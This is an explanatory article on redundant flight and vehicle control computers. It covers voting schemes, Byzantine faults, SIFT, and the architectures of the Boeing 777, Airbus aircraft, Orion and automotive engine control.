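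The crew could also restore a computer after a transient fault. If transient faults were twice as common as permanent ones, never restoring computers would make the loss of the whole group 16 times as likely as restoring them continually would. Restoring them only while the Shuttle was coasting in orbit would make it 1.6 times as likely. The designers left restoration to the crew during these coasting periods, which avoided complicated work during launch or landing.

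None of this protected against a mistake in the software that all four computers shared. At first the Shuttle had no backup for that case, and Sklaroff describes a fifth computer that did only non-critical work. According to NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System*, the designers later gave the fifth computer a backup program, essentially independent of the primary software, because they were concerned about such a mistake and about the complexity of four tightly synchronised computers. As the NASA Office of Logic Design's *Data Processing* explains, this program did not take part in the vote. It ran only during critical phases, when it could take the Shuttle into orbit or back to Earth if the primary software failed.

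The backup system introduced a problem that delayed the first Shuttle flight. On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the scheduled launch, astronauts and technicians tried to initialise the backup software and could not. NASA's Jack Garman later wrote that the fifth computer could not have started properly while the primary software was already running in the other four.

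## How do redundant channels agree closely enough to be compared?

Healthy channels can disagree because their sensors differ slightly and because they take readings at slightly different moments. On the AFTI/F-16, whose three computers ran on separate clocks, engineers assumed a pilot could go from no stick input to full command in a tenth of a second. Two computers that each read the stick 64 times a second could then differ by almost 16% of full command. The engineers had them read it four times as often, which brought the difference below 4%, according to Mackall (1988), in *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System*.

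Rounding adds smaller differences. Processors of different designs may round the same result differently, or add the same numbers in a different order and get a different last digit. These differences hardly matter until the program uses a value to select between calculations. If it switches to another formula at 300 knots, a channel that reads 299.9 and one that reads 300.1 will use different formulas, and their outputs may be far apart.

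### Exact voting

If the channels have identical inputs, programs and timing, a voter can require their outputs to match bit for bit. In *Recovery from Soft Errors in Triplicated Computer Systems Operating in Lock-Step*, Koenig and Holt (1979) drove three small computers from a single clock and compared them a million times a second. They compared only one line of the data bus to keep the experiment simple, and chose the lowest bit because it changes most often and so reveals timing errors quickly.

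When one computer disagreed with the other two, the comparator immediately disconnected it and kept it disconnected. The program then restarted all three computers at the same point, copied memory from a good computer to the bad one, and reconnected it. If a computer had no error to repair, it idled for exactly as long as a repair would have taken, to stay in step with the others.

With exact voting, any disagreement counts as an error, so nobody has to decide how large a difference to allow. But the channels have to stay identical, and in this experiment a failure of the shared clock would have stopped all three.

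Sensors can't meet this standard, so many systems use approximate voting on the sensor readings and exact voting afterwards. On the Space Shuttle, every computer had to accept or reject the same set of readings. United Space Alliance lists mid-value selection as a way for the computers to reduce readings from several sensors measuring the same thing to one number.

### Mid-value selection

When a voter accepts values that are close but not identical, it can be unclear which ones agree. Suppose the voter allows a difference of 0.5 and receives 10.0, 10.4 and 10.8. The middle value agrees with both of the others, but they don't agree with each other. Taking the average avoids having to decide which values agree, but then one wild value shifts the result. Channels that report lists of detected objects have a further problem, because the voter must first work out which objects correspond.

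Mid-value selection needs no agreement at all to produce an output. If only one of three signals is wrong, the middle one is either a good signal or lies between two good signals. Designers usually add some logic to remove the bad signal, and a typical version works like this:

1. Put the three signals in order and pass on the middle one.
2. Compare each signal with the middle one. If the difference exceeds a threshold, add one to that signal's persistence counter. Otherwise, set its counter back to zero.
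3. If a counter reaches its limit, latch the signal out, which means ignoring it until someone resets it, even if it returns to normal.
4. With two signals left, pass on their average and check the difference between them.

Suppose three sensors measure how fast an aircraft's nose is rising, in degrees per second. Sensor A reads a steady 2.0 and sensor B a steady 2.2. Sensor C starts at 2.1, then drifts by 0.5 per cycle. The threshold is 1.0 and the counter limit is four.

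| Cycle | Sensor C | Middle value | Average of all three | C's counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.27 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.43 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.60 | 1 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 2.77 | 2 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.93 | 3 |
| 6 | 5.1 | 2.2 | 3.10 | 4, latched out |

The middle value moves by only 0.1, while the average is wrong by a full degree per second when the system finally removes C.

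A lower threshold detects the fault sooner. The system would latch out C in cycle 4 with a threshold of 0.3, but not until cycle 10 with a threshold of 3.0. However, A and B already differ by 0.2, so at 0.3 a little more noise could remove a healthy sensor. A high threshold avoids this but delays detection. The delay does no harm as long as C is the only fault. But if B jumps to 10 in cycle 5, the middle value becomes 4.6, which is C's wrong reading. Some faults stay hidden much longer. A frozen sensor looks healthy in steady flight, and two sensors frozen at similar values can outvote a correct one.

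The persistence counter makes false rejection less likely without raising the threshold. Suppose noise pushes a healthy signal past the threshold in 1% of samples, at random, and the system takes 64 samples a second. If the system removes a signal after one bad sample, it will reject the healthy signal after about 1.6 seconds on average. If it waits for four bad samples in a row, the average rises to about 18 days, while removal of a real fault is delayed by only about 0.05 seconds. This calculation overstates the benefit in real systems, because a hard turn can keep healthy signals too far apart for many samples in a row, and the counter then offers little protection.

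Logic added to survive a second fault can create new disagreements. NASA's *Test Stories*, a collection of failures in redundant systems, describes a common design that replaces a rejected signal with zero or the middle of the normal range. If one of the two remaining signals then fails, the selector still has three inputs and outputs either the good signal or something between that signal and zero.

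Computers that each run their own selector can disagree if they read the signals at different times. Suppose the threshold is 1.0 and three healthy signals stand at 3.0, about 2.05 and 1.1, with the middle one fluctuating slightly. One computer reads the middle signal as 2.15, finds the lowest too far away, and replaces the lowest with zero. It then selects 2.15 from 3.0, 2.15 and 0. Another reads the middle signal as 1.95, replaces the highest with zero instead, and selects 1.1 from 1.95, 1.1 and 0. Each computer has locked out a different healthy sensor, and the disagreement persists.

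### Integrators that drift apart

A threshold is not enough for a quantity that builds up over time. An integrator is a part of the program that keeps a running total, for example to calculate the aircraft's pitch angle from the rate at which its nose is rising. If one sensor reads 0.1° per second too high, far too little to exceed the threshold in the example, its channel's angle will be wrong by 6° after a minute.

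Designers therefore equalise the integrators by having each channel continually move its total slightly towards the middle value of the three. If a channel corrects at a rate of half the gap per second, the error stops growing at 0.2°, where the correction cancels the drift. But equalisation can hide a slowly failing sensor and gives each channel some influence over the others, so designers usually limit the size of the correction.

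### Unsynchronised computers on the AFTI/F-16

Synchronised channels read their inputs and run each cycle at nearly the same time. Asynchronous channels run on their own clocks, and the voter has to tolerate the resulting differences. General Dynamics chose asynchronous computers for the AFTI/F-16 because it believed synchronising them would introduce a single point of failure, through which lightning or electromagnetic interference could disable all three.

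The differences were hard to tolerate. Each computer averaged the three readings from the stick, but the averages differed slightly because the computers had sampled the stick at different times. Mackall (1983) explains in *AFTI/F-16 Digital Flight Control System Experience* that the control program then multiplied the average by a large factor, which also multiplied the difference. With a factor of ten, a 1% difference between inputs would become a 10% difference between commands. When the commands were too far apart, the monitoring software recorded a failure, and after three surface commands failed, it removed the whole channel. This happened so readily during ground tests that the engineers had to reduce the factors.

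The engineers also had to raise the threshold. It began at 15% of the full command, with a persistence time of four cycles, or about 62 milliseconds. They then added the rate at which the command was changing, so that if a control surface had moved by 5% in the previous cycle, the threshold became 20%. Even the original 15% allowed a faulty command to move the horizontal tail by 3.75°. Mackall notes that at low altitude and high speed, this would jolt the aircraft with more than 3 g, well outside the specification.

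The actuators were a further problem because they had their own failure detectors, which would have reacted to the normal differences between channels. All three computers therefore sent the command calculated by channel B. One channel was in effect controlling the aircraft as long as the commands stayed within the threshold.

Pilots made 118 flights in 1982 and 1983. Comparing the channels revealed one real failure in flight, a loose pin in the aircraft's wiring. It also produced 15 false failures caused by the design, and Mackall lists three more whose cause nobody found. The computers themselves averaged 6,200 hours between failures, against a prediction of 1,200.

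The worst case came on flight 44, when slightly different airspeed and altitude data gave the integrators in the three channels different starting values and their commands drifted apart. Each channel's software marked the other two as failed, although no hardware had failed. The aircraft had an analogue backup for this kind of situation, but it did not take over because the designers had ruled out two simultaneous failures as impossible and the software made no provision for them. The pilot could not reset the system and landed safely with one channel in control.

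Another false failure came from a software switch in the roll controls. When one channel changed the switch and the others did not, the channels calculated different commands. The engineers changed the program so that the channels voted on the switch position, and the new version passed every simulation. When a pilot repeated the manoeuvre, the failure came back, because the program took the vote but still used the unvoted value. The simulations had missed the error because they did not include sensor noise and the timing between the computers varied at random.

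Mackall concluded that this random timing had made the system untestable, because no test programme could cover every possible timing relationship between the computers. Mackall also concluded that the benefits of asynchronous operation were only "postulated". This is strong evidence against the AFTI/F-16's design but weaker evidence against asynchronous channels in general, because the aircraft had unusual control modes, such as moving sideways without turning, that amplified small differences the most. Later flights to assess the aircraft's combat performance revealed no new problems with asynchronous operation.

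### When one unit sends different values to different peers

Synchronised computers avoid most of these problems, but they depend on having the same data, and a single fault can leave them with different data. Majority voting masks a fault in one channel if all the other units observe it in the same way. Loveless, of NASA's Johnson Space Center, calls this a symmetric fault. A fault that the other units observe differently is called a Byzantine fault, and it can make the vote fail.

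Wensley, Lamport and colleagues (1978), in *SIFT*, give an example of three clocks that are meant to stay together by each adopting the middle of the three times. Suppose clock A is at 12 milliseconds and clock B is at 10. Clock C is faulty, and its signal is so poor that A reads it as 13 while B reads it as 9. The middle of A's three values (12, 10 and 13) is its own time, and so is the middle of B's (12, 10 and 9). Neither A nor B corrects itself, so the two good clocks drift apart until the system fails.

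Better voting rules can't solve this with only three units. Suppose a faulty computer C reads a sensor and sends 200 to A and 300 to B. A and B then exchange the values they received, so A has 200 from C and a message from B that C sent 300. But A would receive the same messages if C were healthy and had sent 200 to both, and B were faulty and had passed on the wrong number. In that case A has to use 200, the correct reading, and because it can't distinguish the two cases, it has to use 200 in both. By the same reasoning, B has to use 300, so the two healthy computers calculate from different inputs.

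A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. If C sends 200 to A, 300 to B and 200 to D, and those three exchange what they received, each has two copies of 200 and one of 300, so all three use 200. If C sends three different values, A, B and D all have the same three values and no majority, so they use a preset default. If C is healthy and D passes on a wrong number, A and B each still have two correct copies out of three.

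Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that tolerating m Byzantine faults requires at least 3m + 1 units if messages are unsigned, so one fault requires four. This limit does not apply if messages carry signatures that a faulty unit cannot forge. Three units, A, B and C, are then enough for one fault. If C sends different values to A and B, they can exchange its signed messages and confirm that it did so.

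According to RVS, a German research group, engineers at first paid less attention to Byzantine faults than theorists did, partly because the solutions need so many processors and so much computing. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) describes incidents that suggest this was a mistake. In one of them, a series of Byzantine faults in the digital controls of a major type of fly-by-wire airliner almost led to its grounding.

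The Space Shuttle had a similar fault on the ground on 13 May 2008, during fuelling for mission STS-124. One of the four main computers disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer disagreed with all the rest, and during troubleshooting the last two disagreed with each other. All four computers were healthy. A diode had cracked in a unit that passed data to them, and some of the pulses the unit sent were too small. The computers' receivers differed in sensitivity, so as the crack widened, the computers lost the signal one after another. NASA points out that four computers were enough to tolerate this fault, but that the designers had not written the fault-handling software correctly for it. About 25 years earlier, a technician had fitted the wrong resistors to a data bus in a laboratory, and the reflected signals had split the four computers two against two.

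Timing errors can also cause Byzantine faults. TTP/C is a network designed for cars with electronic steering and braking. When researchers bombarded one of its controller chips with heavy ions, some of the upsets made the chip transmit slightly too early or too late. Chips with slightly fast clocks accepted an early message, while chips with slower clocks rejected it. The network's rules then stopped the two groups from communicating with each other, and in several tests the whole system failed. Later versions of the chip had better protection against upsets.

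Daniels (2022), in *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?*, blames this problem for the shutdown of all three primary flight control computers on an Airbus A330 landing at Taipei in 2020. Daniels (2024), in *Byzantine Generals Attack an Airbus A320*, says that an A320 case, in which the thrust reverser on one engine stayed open during an aborted landing, appears to be a variant.

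### SIFT, from input to reconfiguration

The theory of Byzantine faults grew out of work on SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance), a flight control computer that SRI International designed for NASA in the 1970s. SIFT used ordinary processors and did most of its fault handling in software. Each processor could read the others' memories but write only to its own, so a faulty processor could supply bad data but not overwrite the others' good data.

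The processors first had to agree on the time to within about 50 microseconds. Each processor read every other clock and collected its peers' readings of that clock. If most of these readings agreed, it used the majority value; otherwise it treated the clock as faulty. It then discarded any time not close to at least two others and set its own clock to the middle of the rest. Wensley and colleagues warned that methods of this type "often contain very subtle errors" and need rigorous proof.

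Small input processors read the aircraft's sensors and stored the values for the main processors to fetch. The main processors can receive different versions of a reading from a single source, just as they can with a clock's time, and the same exchange of copies lets them agree on one value.

Three processors then carried out each critical task, such as calculating a command for the elevator. They worked in short cycles, typically 20 milliseconds for the most urgent tasks. While a processor was filling one buffer with new results, the others could read its previous cycle's results from a second buffer, so the three did not have to finish at the same moment. This loose timing also made them less likely to make the same error if a disturbance hit all three at once, because it would probably catch them at different points in the calculation.

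The vote took place at the start of the next cycle. Each processor fetched three copies of every input it needed, each over a different bus, and took the value that at least two copies shared. Because the copies came from identical programs with identical inputs, SIFT could use an exact vote. Voting only on the inputs to each cycle, rather than on every result, greatly reduced bus traffic.

When the copies differed, the processor recorded which processor and bus had supplied the one that disagreed. Errors from one processor over every bus pointed to that processor, while errors from every processor over one bus pointed to the bus or the connection to it. The global executive, a program that also ran in several copies under a vote, collected these reports. It treated a processor as faulty if at least two others had reported it. Byzantine faults could make this diagnosis impossible. If one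 processor sent wrong results to only one other, the global executive could not determine which of the two was at fault. The vote still masked the errors while the system ran diagnostic tasks.

To reconfigure the system, the global executive reassigned the faulty processor's tasks to the remaining ones. Each processor voted on the copies of this instruction before carrying it out, so a single faulty copy could not remove a healthy processor. The change was quick because the programs for critical tasks were usually already in every main processor's memory. Speed mattered because the designers had not tried to make SIFT survive a second failure during a reconfiguration, and their reliability calculation counted any such failure as the loss of the whole system.

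## How are redundant flight computers arranged today?

The Boeing 777 has three main flight computers and uses the median of the three commands they calculate. The Airbus A320 and NASA's Orion spacecraft use computers with two halves that check each other, rather than voting between computers. If the halves disagree, the computer cuts off its own output and another one takes over.

### The Boeing 777's three computers

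When a 777's pilot pulls the control column, sensors convert the movement into electrical signals. Wires carry these to four actuator control electronics units (ACEs), mostly analogue boxes that connect the cockpit controls and the hydraulic actuators to the digital computers. Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, describes how the command then reaches the elevator:

1. The ACEs convert the column's position into numbers and send them over three ARINC 629 buses, which are two-way data cables shared by many units.
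2. Three primary flight computers, called left, centre and right, each calculate how far every control surface should move.
3. Each computer compares its command for each actuator with those from the other two and selects the middle value.
4. The computers send the selected commands back over the buses, and the ACEs convert them into analogue signals that drive the actuators.

Each computer contains three lanes, which all calculate the same commands at the same time. The master lane transmits the results. Suppose the correct elevator command is again 2.00 degrees, and a flipped bit changes it to 12.24 in the left computer's master lane. The other two lanes both calculate 2.00, so they mark the master as failed, and the computer continues without it. Even if the left computer sent the wrong command first, that command would not move the elevator. The three computers are not synchronised, so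 the centre and right computers might calculate 2.00 and 2.01, and the middle value of 2.00, 2.01 and 12.24 is 2.01.

Voting between lanes cannot help if a whole computer loses power, because all three of its lanes stop. The other two computers cover that case. The spare lanes also help airlines avoid cancelling flights. A 777 may carry passengers for up to ten days with two failed lanes, provided they are in different computers, and for one day with a whole computer not working.

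The ACEs share the control surfaces, so losing one ACE disables some actuators and spoilers but has little or no effect on how the aircraft handles. *Multiaxis redundant fly-by-wire primary flight control system* (Buus, 1996), a Boeing patent on this kind of design, adds a check on the conversion to analogue, in which the ACE converts the analogue signal back to digital and compares it with the original command.

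Each elevator has two actuators, and normally both push all the time. No two actuators are exactly alike, so they would push the elevator toward slightly different positions and twist it. To prevent this, the flight computers read a pressure sensor in each actuator and adjust the commands until the pressures match. If one actuator fails, its ACE lets it move with the elevator at a limited speed while the other keeps control. If both fail, they lock the elevator in place so that it cannot flutter.

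If all three computers or the buses fail, the ACEs switch to direct mode, in which they use signals from the cockpit controls without the flight computers. Pilots can also select this mode with a switch. It lacks features such as stall protection, but the aircraft remains easy enough to fly. Separate mechanical links still control two spoiler panels and the trim of the horizontal stabiliser, the surface to which the elevators are attached.

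### One program on three kinds of processor

The nine lanes that Bartley calls identical all do the same calculations, but their hardware and compilers differ. Yeh (2005), in *Method and apparatus for obtaining high integrity and availability in multi-channel systems*, a later Boeing patent application, explains that the three lanes in each computer have different processors (an Intel 80486, a Motorola 68040 and an AMD 29050) and different compilers, the programs that translate source code into a processor's instructions.

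If one of these processor types has a design fault that makes it multiply two particular numbers wrongly, one lane in every computer gives a wrong answer when those numbers come up. The other two lanes in each computer outvote it, so all three computers stay in use.

For the 777, Boeing wrote one program in Ada for all the lanes and compiled it for the three processors. Hill (1997), the former chief engineer for the aircraft's embedded software, recalls in *Comments on aspects of Mary Schiavo's book "Flying Blind, Flying Safe"* that the original plan was to write the source code in three languages. Boeing chose the single program after long study. Hill says that both approaches had advantages and disadvantages, without listing them, but that the change raised Boeing's short-term costs, so a quick saving is unlikely to have been the reason.

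The program has about 132,000 lines, according to *Boeing's Seventh Wonder* (Norris, 1995). Using one program lets engineers concentrate their checking on it, but any mistake they miss reaches all nine lanes. How much three programs would have helped depends on how often separately written programs fail on the same inputs. Direct mode gives some protection because it bypasses the program. However, lanes that all made the same error would still agree, so the pilots would probably have to recognise the problem and switch to direct mode themselves.

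Yeh considered three lanes per computer expensive and proposed a two-lane design. With two lanes, a design fault in one type of processor would cause a disagreement that no computer could resolve, so all of them could shut down at once. Yeh therefore calls the two-lane design fail-passive for such faults, while the 777's design is fail-operational.

Yeh's ACEs would compare the two lanes of each computer and keep an error score that rises when the lanes differ by more than a threshold and falls when they don't. This can catch intermittent faults that escape a persistence counter that resets to zero after every good sample. If two in every three samples are bad, such a counter never gets past two, while a score that rises and falls by one reaches four after eight samples.

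### Command and monitoring lanes on Airbus aircraft

Airbus also divides each flight computer into two lanes, but gives them different jobs. The command lane controls the actuators, and the monitoring lane checks the command lane. Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001), in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*, describe them as two independent computers that sit side by side to make maintenance easier. Each lane has its own processor, memory, power supply and input/output circuits.

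The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), the type involved in the 2025 JetBlue upset, and three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs). All five are active at once, each controlling some functions and standing by for others. For example, when the pilot pulls the sidestick, the command lane of the ELAC controlling the elevators might calculate an elevator angle of 2.00 degrees and send it to the actuators, while the monitoring lane calculates 2.03. The difference is below the threshold, so the ELAC stays in control. The monitoring lane also checks that the elevator has moved to the position it calculated.

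If a flipped bit changes one lane's command to 12.24, the difference between the lanes exceeds the threshold. If the difference lasts for a set time, relays disconnect the computer from the rest of the aircraft. Both lanes stop together, so there is no need to identify the faulty one. A healthy computer continually signals to the others that it is working. When its outputs stop, so does the signal, and a standby computer takes over almost instantly, with little or no jerk of the control surfaces.

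Unlike voting, this method can let a wrong command through briefly, until the relays open. The designers therefore assess how errors too small or too brief to trigger the relays would affect the aircraft's handling and structural loads.

*Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris) describes how control passes between the primary and secondary computers, called PRIMs and SECs, on the A340-600. PRIM1 normally controls pitch through one actuator on each elevator. If PRIM1 or one of those actuators fails, PRIM2 takes over using the other actuator on each side. Control can then pass to SEC1, and then to the other SEC. Any one of these four computers is enough to control the aircraft. Three would meet the safety targets, and the fourth lets an airline take off with one already broken.

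A monitoring lane can fail unnoticed as long as the command lane works. Suppose a command lane sends a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours, and once in a million hours the monitoring lane loses its ability to stop such commands. If the monitoring lane is tested after every 10 hours of flying, a dangerous command gets through about once in 2 billion hours. If it is tested only every 1,000 hours, one gets through about once in 20 million hours. Airbus computers typically test themselves whenever the aircraft is powered up, which happens at least once a day.

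### How Airbus makes its computers different

Airbus uses more than one kind of processor and more than one program. Thomson-CSF built the A320's ELACs around the 68010 processor, while SFENA and Aerospatiale built the SECs around the 80186. The two types also have different specifications, and within each type the command and monitoring lanes run different software. There are therefore four programs, although Briere and colleagues say one would be enough to perform the function.

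Using different software in the two lanes of a computer makes it less likely that both will make the same mistake, which could drive a control surface the wrong way without the lanes disagreeing. Having two types of computer makes it less likely that a design fault will shut down every computer and leave the pilots without electrical control. The SECs are also simpler, because they leave out functions such as the flight envelope protections, which keep the aircraft within safe limits of speed and attitude.

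The programs are not completely separate. Engineers wrote much of the specification for the A340's primary computers in a graphical language, and a tool turned it into code, using one translator for the command lane and another for the monitoring lane. A fault in one translator would affect only one lane, but a mistake in a shared part of the specification would affect both. Airbus treats different programs as an additional precaution that does not reduce the effort required on software quality, according to Briere and colleagues.

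Traverse and colleagues report two flights on which having different types of computer helped. On an A320, the air conditioning failed and the temperature rose until both ELACs stopped working. One batch of ELACs contained a component whose temperature range did not quite match the specification. On an A340, an unusual hardware fault in a single component disabled all three PRIMs until a reset restored them. In both cases the other type of computer was still available. These events provide good evidence for using different hardware but little evidence about using different software, because neither began with a programming mistake.

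Because there are now fewer component suppliers, two design teams that choose their parts independently may end up with some of the same ones. Airbus therefore has the teams agree in advance to use different components. For the A380, they chose a PowerPC processor for the PRIMs and a SHARC for the SECs.

### Orion's four self-checking modules

In April 2026, Orion carried four astronauts around the Moon on the Artemis II mission. Its computers manage almost every safety-critical function, according to daily.dev's *How NASA Built Artemis II's Fault-Tolerant Computer*. 512 Pixels' *Building Artemis II's Fault-Tolerant Computer* contrasts Orion with Apollo, whose crews used switches and relays to manage critical power and life-support equipment.

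*Artemis II's Fault-Tolerant Computer* (Kugler, 2026) describes Orion's two vehicle management computers, each with two flight control modules. Each module is a self-checking pair of processors, so eight processors run the flight software in parallel. The spacecraft acts on the output of the first healthy module in a fixed priority order.

Suppose a thruster should fire for 200 milliseconds, but radiation flips a bit in one of the first module's two processors, changing its output to 1,224. The processors' outputs no longer match, so the module sends nothing. The thruster then uses the 200-millisecond command from the second module, which is next in the order. If the second module had also sent nothing, the command would come from the third, or failing that the fourth.

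In *There's A Traitor Among Us*, a NASA video on Byzantine faults, Hodson says that Orion uses self-checking pairs, while the Space Launch System, the rocket that launched it, uses voting. Some accounts describe Orion as having three computers that vote, possibly through confusion with the rocket.

Switching modules would cause a jump in the commands if the modules had been working from different data. To avoid this, Orion uses time-triggered Ethernet, which carries each message at a scheduled time, and runs its programs on a fixed timetable. As a result, daily.dev explains, all four modules receive identical inputs and produce identical outputs.

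Orion uses triple redundancy in its memory to correct single-bit errors, so a flipped bit need not silence a whole module. The spacecraft can lose three modules within 22 seconds and continue safely on the last one, according to A Learning Day's *Artemis II fault tolerance* (2026).

Orion's eight processors all run the same flight software, so a mistake in it could affect all of them. Orion therefore also carries simpler, separately developed backup software that runs on different hardware and under a different operating system. The Space Shuttle's backup software, by contrast, ran on the same type of computer as its main software.

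### Surviving a second fault

| | Boeing 777 | Airbus A320 | Orion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main computers | Three, with three lanes each | Five, with two lanes each | Four modules, with two processors each |
| Command used | Middle of three | That of the active computer | That of the first healthy module |
| Effect of one wrong calculation | The other lanes outvote it | The computer disconnects | The module falls silent |
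| If the main computers all fail | Direct mode, plus mechanical links to two spoilers and the stabiliser trim | Mechanical links to the rudder and stabiliser | Backup software on separate hardware |

On the 777, a second failed lane does little harm if it is in a different computer, because each computer still has at least two good lanes. If both failed lanes are in the same computer, its remaining lane cannot be checked against another, but the other two computers are unaffected. If two whole computers fail, the last one can no longer compare its commands with theirs, but if one of its three lanes becomes faulty, the other two can still outvote it.

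A system with three self-checking pairs survives two faults in different pairs, whether they occur together or one after the other. Four voting computers survive a second fault only if they remove the first faulty computer before the second one fails. Pairs need more processors, however, because each faulty processor takes a working one out of service with it. Three pairs contain six processors, whereas five voting processors are enough to outvote two simultaneous faults.

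The more serious weakness of a pair is that both halves may produce the same wrong answer, which the pair then keeps sending, and no other computer outvotes it. On the 777, if two lanes of one computer agreed on a wrong command, the middle value of the three computers would still be correct. The 777 is therefore better protected against a wrong output from one computer, but it needs nine lanes and a comparison between computers. Airbus reduces the risk by giving the two halves different software.

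Spare computers also cannot make up for missing sensor data. The 777 has three radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, and its computers use the middle reading. If one altimeter fails and the other two later disagree by more than a set amount, the computers reject both, and functions that need the height have to operate without it.

Airbus aircraft have three units that measure airspeed and motion. If only one still works, the flight computers can partly check it by other means, such as using its reading of how fast the nose is rising to estimate vertical acceleration and comparing that estimate with a separate accelerometer. If all three units fail, the computers move the control surfaces in proportion to the stick's movement, as on a conventional aircraft. The pilots keep control but lose the flight envelope protections.

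### Separate power, hydraulics, wiring and location

A flight computer can't move the elevators if the actuators it controls have no hydraulic pressure, so the A340-600's PRIM1 and PRIM2 computers use different hydraulic circuits. PRIM1 uses the green circuit for both elevators, while PRIM2 uses the blue circuit on the left and the yellow one on the right. If a leak disables the green circuit, PRIM2 takes over with actuators that still have pressure.

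Combinations of faults can still disable control surfaces. SmartCockpit's *A340 ELEV REDUND LOST* describes an A340 that has lost its green hydraulic circuit and the primary computer PRIM2. All its ailerons and both elevators still work, but a third failure, such as the loss of the secondary computer SEC2, can disable some ailerons and one or both elevators.

There are too many such combinations to work out by hand, so Airbus developed a program for the A340 to generate them. Engineers entered a proposed arrangement of computers, actuators, hydraulic circuits and electrical supplies, along with events such as the simultaneous shutdown of all engines. For each combination, the program calculated which surfaces would still work and how fast the aircraft could roll. It listed the combinations that were too likely for the amount of control they left. It could also assume that the aircraft had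 taken off with one computer already broken.

Boeing designed each channel to be able to fly the aircraft alone. Some earlier fly-by-wire systems had a main and a backup computer each for roll, pitch and yaw. If both roll computers failed, the other four could not control roll. In Buus's design, each of the three channels controls the rudder, one elevator, one aileron and at least one pair of spoilers, and has its own hydraulic system and power supply.

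The 777's flight controls have three power systems of their own, which normally draw on two small dedicated generators on each engine. If those fail, the systems can use the aircraft's main electrical supply, batteries, or a ram air turbine, a small propeller that drops into the airflow and drives a generator. The A320 has two main electrical networks with no point in common, an emergency generator, and two batteries. It also has three hydraulic circuits, any one of which is enough to control the aircraft, and a ram air turbine can pressurise one of them if all the engines stop.

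Separate supplies give little protection if their cables and pipes run side by side. If a spinning engine part breaks up, the fragments can cut through the fuselage and anything in their path. Airbus therefore places the flight computers in three different locations. Some of the wiring to the actuators runs under the floor, some overhead and some through the cargo compartment. The monitoring wires also take a different route from the control wires, so the same damage is less likely to both cause a wrong command and prevent its detection.

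Placing computers far apart protects against local damage, such as an engine fragment that could destroy two computers in the same rack even if they were of different types. Using different designs protects against shared faults, because two identical computers could both fail from the same unsuitable component wherever they are in the aircraft, as the A320's ELACs did when they overheated.

Airbus used both kinds of protection in the A380. Its earlier fly-by-wire airliners moved the control surfaces with hydraulic power alone, but the A380 can also move them with electric power, so a problem that affects only the hydraulics leaves some actuators working. Airbus slides (2004) also describe a last-resort backup, which was mechanical on the A320 and electrical on the A380. Airbus expected the need for it to be extremely improbable and did not count it towards certification.

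## How do cars arrange redundancy in steering, braking and driving computers?

Most car ECUs do not use majority voting. When they detect a fault, they shut down the function they control or reduce it to something simpler. If the power steering motor switches off, the driver can still steer through the steering column, although it takes more effort. If an engine controller fails, the car loses power and the driver can coast to the side of the road.

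Voting would add cost and bulk without making these failures much safer. *EGAS Architecture Concept*, an automotive engineer's blog post, compares the hardware that several arrangements need. A single monitored channel needs one processing unit and two switches that can cut off its output, while a two-out-of-three system needs three processing units and six switches. The extra parts raise the cost of every car, so the total is large for a manufacturer that builds a million cars a year.

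Cars use comparison almost everywhere and backups where a function has to continue, but they rarely use voting between computers. Suppose the engine controller should request 80 newton metres of torque, but a flipped bit changes this to 208. If a second processor calculates 80, a comparator can detect the disagreement, but it cannot determine which number is right, so it can only stop the output. A backup controller can keep the engine running, but only after a check has found that the main controller is faulty. With a third processor that also calculates 80, a voter can pass on 80 without interruption.

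### Two cores in lockstep

In a lockstep microcontroller, two processor cores execute the same instructions while hardware compares their outputs. A typical design works like this:

1. Both cores receive the same instructions and data, but the second core receives them about two clock cycles later.
2. The first core's results go to the memory and the rest of the chip. A copy waits in a buffer for two cycles.
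3. When the second core produces its result, a comparator checks it against the copy, bit by bit.
4. If the two differ, the comparator raises an error signal, and the chip resets itself or cuts off its outputs.

The two cores run two clock cycles apart because they share one chip. A brief dip in supply voltage then hits them at different points in the program, so they are unlikely to make the same error. At 200 MHz, two cycles last ten nanoseconds, which is too short to affect steering or braking.

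Lockstep needs little extra hardware because it duplicates only the core. The chip usually has a single memory protected by an error-correcting code, and programmers can write software as if the chip had one processor. But like any pair of processors running the same program on the same inputs, lockstep cores cannot detect a mistake in the program or a false sensor reading.

### Engine control on three levels

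In a modern engine, sensors and a motor replace the cable that once connected the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. A fault could therefore open the throttle when the driver has not touched the pedal. A German industry working group developed a standard way to prevent this, the E-Gas monitoring concept, which Texas Instruments recommends as a well-trusted design for other systems too. It has three levels:

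1. The first level runs the engine. It reads the pedal, calculates the torque and controls the throttle, fuel and ignition. It also checks its sensors and actuators, for example by comparing two pedal sensors.
2. The second level checks the first with separate, simpler software. For a light press on the pedal, it might calculate that the engine should produce no more than 100 newton metres. If the torque is 208 and stays too high for a set time, this level cuts power to the throttle motor, and a spring moves the valve to a nearly closed position.
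3. The third level checks the processor. A separate monitoring chip sends it a test problem with a known answer. If the answer comes back wrong or late too often, the monitoring chip cuts power to the throttle motor itself.

The third level is necessary because the first two often run on the same microcontroller. If a broken adder corrupts both the torque and the limit on the torque, the second level may miss the error, but the adder will probably also produce a wrong answer to the test problem. The monitoring chip never has to calculate a throttle position, so it can be simple, but it also cannot take over the engine.

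Descriptions of the concept differ on where its second level runs. Texas Instruments shows the first two levels on different processing units of one microcontroller, but leaves the choice to the designer. In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Steer-by-Wire Steering System With Active Steering* (2018), a study for the US road safety agency NHTSA, Becker, Brewer and colleagues put the second level in an auxiliary controller that collects its own inputs.

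A failed monitor gives no protection, so the E-Gas guidelines call for testing the shut-off paths in every driving cycle. They also call for staged reactions to faults, and permit stopping the engine only if no milder response would keep the car controllable.

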